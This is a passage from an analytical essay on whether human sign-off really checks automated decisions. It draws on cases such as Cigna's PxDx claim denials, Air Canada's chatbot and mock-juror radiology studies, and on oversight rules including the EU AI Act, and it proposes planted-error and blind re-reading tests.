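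Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Its lawyers later called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label hardly matters for oversight, because if a doctor adds nothing to the result of matching a claim against a list, the match determines the outcome.

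Patients could still expose mistakes by appealing, but Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because the patient had no previous record of the deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. As in call centres, the company learns about wrong decisions mostly from unusually persistent customers.

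Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 over its use of algorithms to deny health claims. In March 2025 a federal judge let some of them continue with claims that the company had broken its duties to them and engaged in unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the decision to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge did not decide whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

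Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue those two claims. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, but there were no such letters for these three and they had no evidence to the contrary, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers in other cases have also denied using an algorithm on the plaintiffs' claims, which is difficult to disprove. A patient who receives a letter with a doctor's signature cannot tell how long the doctor spent on it.

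The patients sued Cigna and not the doctors who signed, so these doctors were not a moral crumple zone, at least in this lawsuit. Their signatures seem to have made Cigna's decisions look like medical ones.

### A chatbot with nobody beside it

The Air Canada case shows what can happen when no employee checks a chatbot's answers before customers see them. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and its staff refused the refund.

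Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the company to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot's reply had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.

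Moffatt's was a civil claim for money, whereas Vasquez faced a criminal prosecution after a death, so comparing the two cases doesn't show that a firm carries the blame once it has removed the people who might otherwise carry it. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes in civil cases, so Air Canada would probably still have owed the money if a call-centre worker had given Moffatt the same wrong answer. The Moffatt ruling does show that a firm can't escape liability by blaming its software, though as a small-claims decision it does not bind other courts.

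### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Most medical malpractice cases settle out of court, so few public verdicts exist on doctors who disagreed with AI. Michael Bernstein and co-authors have instead tested how members of the public judge invented cases. Their latest study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes it.

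The researchers had 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then after seeing its flag. This differs from "double reading" in breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram.

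| What the radiologist did | Mock jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Read once, after the AI's flag | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Read before the flag and again after it | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

These counts come from AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), whose second paragraph mistakenly reverses the result. The gap is about 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Jurors were about 41 percent more likely to side with the patient after a single reading than after a double reading.

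The share for two readings was close to what the team had found in scenarios without AI, so the extra reading seems to have removed the additional blame for contradicting the AI but not the ordinary blame for missing a bleed. An earlier study by the team, published in *NEJM AI*, had more than 1,300 participants. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing an abnormality the AI has found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

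Mock jurors were also more lenient towards radiologists who had agreed with the AI. Knowing the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient towards those who had wrongly disagreed with it. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggests that the public may believe AI is more accurate than it is. Courts could reduce this unfairness fairly easily by letting jurors hear how often the tool is wrong.

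The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the procedure. Their response is defensible, since someone who looks twice has arguably taken more care. But a hospital could adopt the procedure for its effect in court without finding many more bleeds. In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who gave an opinion before seeing the AI's rarely changed it afterwards, even when the AI was right. A second reading also takes time that the radiologist could spend on another patient.

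Real juries may judge differently. These participants read a short description online, whereas a jury hears lawyers and expert witnesses and must agree on a verdict. The study also covered only a case where the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. Nobody has shown that reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

### The pressure to agree

Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the study, argues in Penn State's account that contradicting AI has become too risky for radiologists, since they can expect it to count against them if they are wrong. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist thinks are normal, and ten of them contain a bleed. If all ten led to trials and jurors behaved as they did in the study, a radiologist who had read each scan only once would lose seven or eight. Accepting every flag would avoid those losses and catch the ten bleeds. But the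 other 990 patients might have further tests, and any who were having a stroke could wait longer for a drug they needed quickly.

The legal incentive is weaker when the AI finds nothing, because a radiologist who misses the same cancer can expect some sympathy from jurors. Radiologists still gain nothing legally by missing a cancer, but they risk less by relying on the AI when it gives no sign of its mistake. Baird's defensive radiologist would therefore be quite good at catching what the AI flags and no better than before at catching what it misses. An employer who saw only the number of bleeds found might think legal pressure was working well.

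### What malpractice insurers will cover

Insurance can keep a person in a role even if no law requires one. According to Works in Progress, some malpractice policies cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed and authenticated, and exclude diagnoses that software issues by itself. A hospital with such a policy that let software report alone would have to pay any malpractice damages itself, or persuade the manufacturer or another insurer to cover them.

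This gives hospitals a strong reason to employ someone to sign reports, but a weaker reason to give that person time to read. The radiologists in Huang's study spent 189 seconds on an ordinary X-ray report, which would cost about $14 at the average radiologist's pay of $520,000 for 2,000 hours a year. A ten-second signature would cost about 70 cents. If the insurer accepted either as a review, the hospital could stay insured while spending about a twentieth as much on the radiologist's time.

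Insurers have a reason to object to this because they pay for the errors that a hurried radiologist misses. They could ask for reading times or refuse to pay if nobody had opened the scan. They could also drop the exclusion once they had enough claims data to price coverage for autonomous software. The signer's job would then lose one of its protections as abruptly as truck drivers lost the task of setting out warning triangles.

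### Careful signers and cheap signatures

The case for making someone liable is that people take more care when a mistake could end their careers. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress for over 52 percent of breast-imaging specialists. Bauer (2026) argues that liability might also preserve skill as a signal of competence. A radiologist who can show good results without AI should be easier to defend in court and perhaps easier to hire, which would give both doctor and hospital a reason to keep up unaided practice that otherwise looks wasteful.

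The effect of liability depends on who bears it. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that bore the full harm from its errors maintained more skill than one that bore 30 percent of it. An individual signer can't choose to maintain more skill if the employer sets the caseload and the training budget, so making that person liable may cause a lot of worry without adding much practice. *Radiologist burnout* cites another survey, in which 41 percent of European radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI and 41 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Sharing responsibility puts some pressure on the people who can fix the software.

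A firm may also find it cheaper to have someone take the blame than to make the system safer. If a better braking system cost $1 million a year and prevented $3 million in harm, a firm that bore the full cost of the harm would buy it. If blaming the operator reduced the firm's share to 20 percent, the system would save the firm only $600,000, so the firm would not buy it. This argument is weaker for damages than for criminal penalties and bad publicity, because an operator on an ordinary wage can't pay $3 million and the victims will seek the money from the firm.

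Employers already hold much of the data needed to determine which of these effects dominates. The three patterns below are predictions.

| | Careful signer | Signer who agrees defensively | Signature bought for cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Longer on difficult cases | Longer when about to disagree | Seconds, whatever the case |
| Overrides when the machine is wrong | Common | Rare if disagreeing is risky | Almost none |
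| Overrides when the machine is right | Rare | Rare | Almost none |
| Refusing to sign | Allowed, and sometimes happens | Allowed, but feels dangerous | Costs pay or position |

A very short time per case can rule out a real review, as Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds does, but a long time is much weaker evidence that someone was paying attention. Vasquez was on public roads for 39 minutes before the crash but spent about a third of the driving time looking down.

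Override rates are informative only if someone knows which outputs were wrong. If a machine errs in 2 percent of cases and the signer overrides 2 percent, the signer may have caught every error or picked cases at random. Planting known errors or having a second person independently review a sample would help show which. The employer should also separate the machine's false alarms from its misses, because a signer trying to avoid blame may handle them very differently.

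The power to refuse is harder to measure, since a signer may formally have it but have too much work to use it. Vasquez could brake, but she had no say in Uber's decision to send her out alone. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, and one denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken that doctor about five years.

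## Rules that require a human, and whether anyone measures the result

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 such policies on governments' use of algorithms and compared them with the evidence on how well people oversee machines. Green concluded that most of the evidence is against the policies.

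### Green's review of 41 policies

Green searched recent legislation, academic papers, news stories, and agency and vendor documents. Of the 41 policies, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned risk scores in US criminal justice and the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff recognised many wrong scores. The search can't show how common each kind of rule is, but it covers prominent rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

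Twenty of the policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress that a person must be free to depart from the machine's advice. Only seven require the person's contribution to be "meaningful", and none of them defines the word.

A rule against solely automated decisions is the easiest to get around, because an organisation can add someone who approves everything. Letting people override the system helps only if they do so at the right times, and Green found that they usually don't. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Guidance on "meaningful" review also suggests explaining the algorithm to its overseers, but in several experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice.

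Green's second finding is that these policies do harm even when nobody expects much of the overseer, because they make a poor algorithm look safe to adopt and shift the blame for its errors to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, their chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

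Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool. Green does not want a person in every decision, because more human involvement could make the results worse when an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

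Sterz and colleagues read the same research as mixed. They point to operators who did catch machines' errors, and to designs that make better use of people. In one design, software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it without human input. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, restricting people's choices in this way made the final decisions more accurate.

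Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. The second readers in Sossavi's mammography study did reduce errors, but only because the first readers were often wrong, so there is still reason to test each arrangement. The more serious problem with Green's proposal is that it holds the algorithm to a standard that existing human decisions may not meet. An agency that couldn't afford the experiments might keep a worse process that nobody had tested.

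### A doctor's review and a doctor's signature

US rules on medical imaging mostly require a doctor to be involved. Under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan may aid a radiologist's review but not replace it. Triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans, may not remove cases from the reading queue. Vara's European certificate, by contrast, lets software clear some mammograms on its own.

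The FDA requires the maker of a marking tool to show that readers perform better with it. This is useful because it tests the person and the machine together, which few other rules do. However, the test happens before the tool goes on sale, and an average can hide errors that matter for oversight. A tool could pass because readers found more of the cancers it marked, even if they missed more of the ones it did not mark, as Taib's readers did.

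Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays a doctor for reading a scan if the doctor personally interprets it and writes a report for the patient's record. The fee does not depend on how long the doctor spends on the scan. Like the malpractice policies that exclude autonomous software, this payment rule protects radiologists' jobs but does not ensure they have enough time to read scans well.

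Laws on insurance denials go slightly further. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and to consider the patient's own history. Signing batches of denials without reading the patients' files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would not meet that standard. The law also requires insurers to review periodically how well their AI tools perform, but not to test whether the doctors notice the tools' mistakes.

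### Competence and authority in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override them and stop them safely. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

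As of December 2026, neither duty applies. Both were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff in AI, so employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

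One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They published a standard on quality management that month but were still developing the rest.

The Act will apply unevenly across the four industries. It will apply to most diagnostic imaging software from the 2028 date. Warehouse software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or evaluates their performance will be covered from the 2027 date. Article 14 will not apply directly to warehouse robots, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery into separate rules. The European Commission must add requirements like those in Article 14 to these machinery rules by August 2028, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. Trucks also come under separate vehicle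 law. An AI agent that answers ordinary customer questions is not on the high-risk list.

Even where the duties apply, they list the abilities an overseer needs without setting a standard for them. An overseer can know about automation bias and still follow wrong advice. Article 14 is more specific about identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. If each person rejects 60 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop 84 percent. The second person adds almost nothing if the same lookalikes fool both.

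### Rules that require recent practice

Nuclear power and aviation have rules that protect skill more directly. According to Gan and Gan, US reactor operators keep an active licence only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary.

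An operator must work at least 56 to 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. These hours keep the operator familiar with the plant, but most presumably pass without an emergency. A regulator therefore learns more about whether the operator could handle one from the annual test and the simulator practice.

An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This mainly exercises handling skills, whereas the pilots Casner studied had lost more of the thinking skills needed when automation fails. Pilots take other proficiency tests, but in 2016 government auditors found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient in manual flight. The agency had encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying manually, but had little ability to find out how often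 they did.

A similar rule requires American doctors who read mammograms to interpret at least 960 examinations every two years. Those who fall short must read under supervision before they can work alone again. The count was a reasonable measure of practice when every reading was unaided, but a doctor who reads all 960 with AI may satisfy the rule while getting little practice at finding what the AI misses. In Gan and Gan's model of verification capacity, that is the skill that matters when the checker fails, so a rule for automated work would have to count unaided readings separately.

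### Review that shrinks, and people on request

Utah is trying a rule that reduces human review as cases accumulate. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions, as Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

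Acne is a sensible place to try this, since the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. But 100 patients is a small sample. If 1 percent of prescriptions were wrong, the first 100 would have a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. Even after 500 prescriptions without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be 0.6 percent.

These calculations also assume that the physician recognises every error. If 5 percent of prescriptions are wrong and the physician notices 40 percent of those, the first 100 patients would include about five errors, the physician would notice about two, and the AI would appear to be 98 percent accurate. Careless review would therefore make it easier to justify less review. Utah could guard against this by having a second physician assess some of the first 100 cases without seeing the AI's choice.

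Some laws instead give the person affected a right to reach a human. The GDPR does this for certain fully automated decisions, and Green found similar rights in many of the laws that restrict such decisions. These rights help only people who suspect that something went wrong and ask for help, often after the harm has occurred. Spain passed a customer-service law in December 2025 that requires large companies to let callers speak to a person, with a target of answering 95 percent of such calls within three minutes. A company can meet that target even if the person who answers has no power to correct a mistake.

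| Rule | What it requires | What someone measures | If the human misses an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for marking tools | Software that supports a radiologist's review | Readers' performance with the tool, before sale | The tool stays on the market; the patient may sue |
| Medicare payment | A doctor's own interpretation and written report | Whether there is a report | The doctor has usually been paid already |
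| California law on denials | A qualified professional who considers the patient's history | The AI tool's performance | The patient can appeal |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to override and stop the system; competent staff | Not settled, as most standards are unfinished | Fines are possible if the firm breached a duty |
| Reactor operators | Minimum shifts each quarter | Hours worked and an annual test | Supervised work follows too few shifts, not a missed error |
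| Airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Recent flights, plus separate proficiency tests | The pilot is barred for lack of practice, not for a missed error |
| Utah acne pilot | Full review, then less | The physician's judgement of the prescriptions | The AI looks more accurate than it is |
| Spanish customer-service law | A person on request | Waiting time | The company can still meet its target |

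### Checklists and tests

None of these rules requires routine measurement of how many more problems are caught because a human oversees the system in use. Regulators could more easily check compliance by asking a list of questions, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes similar checks, such as whether a firm has documented its oversight arrangements and whether users can switch the AI off. It also proposes assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, which documents alone can't establish.

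Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such checklists with experiments in which overseers face real or simulated errors. Experiments show whether oversight works, but they need specialist staff, and the results may not transfer to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt, and warn that without concrete standards, a firm could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. A regulator could prevent this by setting the pass mark before the experiment.

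A framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, helps define what to test. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for the person: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. Remote assistants for trucks mostly do the first.

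The framework also distinguishes people who correct single outputs from those who watch for patterns and those who enforce the rules. In a hospital, these might be a radiologist, a safety officer and a governance committee that can restrict the software. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting these roles. Applying it to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The template can expose a badly designed arrangement, but it doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Its designers list evaluation as an open problem.

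### How a regulator could measure added detection

Planting known errors is the most direct way to estimate how often human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Suppose a hospital department reads 10,000 X-rays a month with AI, and the AI is wrong in only ten. A regulator could mix 100 past cases with known AI errors into the normal work. If radiologists caught 70, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 60 to 79 percent. At the 189 seconds per report that Huang and colleagues measured, reading the extra cases would take about five hours, though preparing them would take longer.

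Planting all 100 test cases in one month would make errors 11 times as common as usual, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Spreading the cases over a year would less than double the error rate, but the regulator would have to wait a year for the result. The regulator should choose the cases, since an employer could plant easy ones. Staff should know that tests occur, and the system must withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it. Even then, a fake emergency could delay a real patient's care. A test with trucks would have to use a simulator or a closed track.

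Blind re-reading can reveal errors that testers did not think to plant. A second expert assesses a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the radiologist's decision. If the hospital has kept the AI's original output, the comparison shows how many of the AI's errors the radiologist corrected and how many of its correct results the radiologist overturned. The regulator can then judge whether the radiologist and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

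This method is expensive when errors are rare. Re-reading all 10,000 X-rays would take 525 hours, cost about $136,500 at the average American radiologist's pay, and turn up at most ten AI errors. If the first radiologist had caught seven of them, the true share caught could be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. The regulator could get more information for the money by sampling more heavily where a second program disagreed with the AI, then weighting the results to match the full caseload. The second expert will make mistakes too, so disputed cases need further review. Anyone who finds a missed fracture during the audit must also tell the patient.

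Override logs cost much less. For each case, software can record the machine's output, the final decision, the time taken and whether the person opened the evidence. Logs can reveal batch signing within a day, and Green would use them to check whether overrides treat racial groups differently. But they can't show which overrides were right. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the human is not really deciding, and a regulator might be tempted to set a minimum override rate. In the X-ray example, a minimum of 1 percent would force 100 overrides a month, and at least 90 of them would be wrong. Detailed logs also let managers watch staff closely and press them to work faster.

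Drills run without the machine test whether people could take over from it. A hospital can use archived scans, so that no patient is denied a helpful tool. A call centre can send some chats straight to staff for an hour, though this makes queues longer. Drills take time away from normal work and, as Taib's experiment showed, can overstate how much people catch while the machine is running. A regulator therefore needs to test people both with and without the machine.

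Overseers also need to hear what happens to their corrections. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students for three months. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. A better interface made the task more interesting but did not resolve this uncertainty. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, but people who never learn what became of their corrections have little chance to improve and less reason to keep looking for errors.

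A poor test result should have consequences for the employer. If radiologists catch 20 percent of planted errors, the hospital could give them more time, change how the software displays its advice or limit the cases it handles. Retraining them would be cheaper, but the hospital would have to test them again to know whether it had worked. If nothing helped them catch more errors, the regulator could still allow the software based on its own error rate, but should stop counting the radiologists' review as a safeguard.
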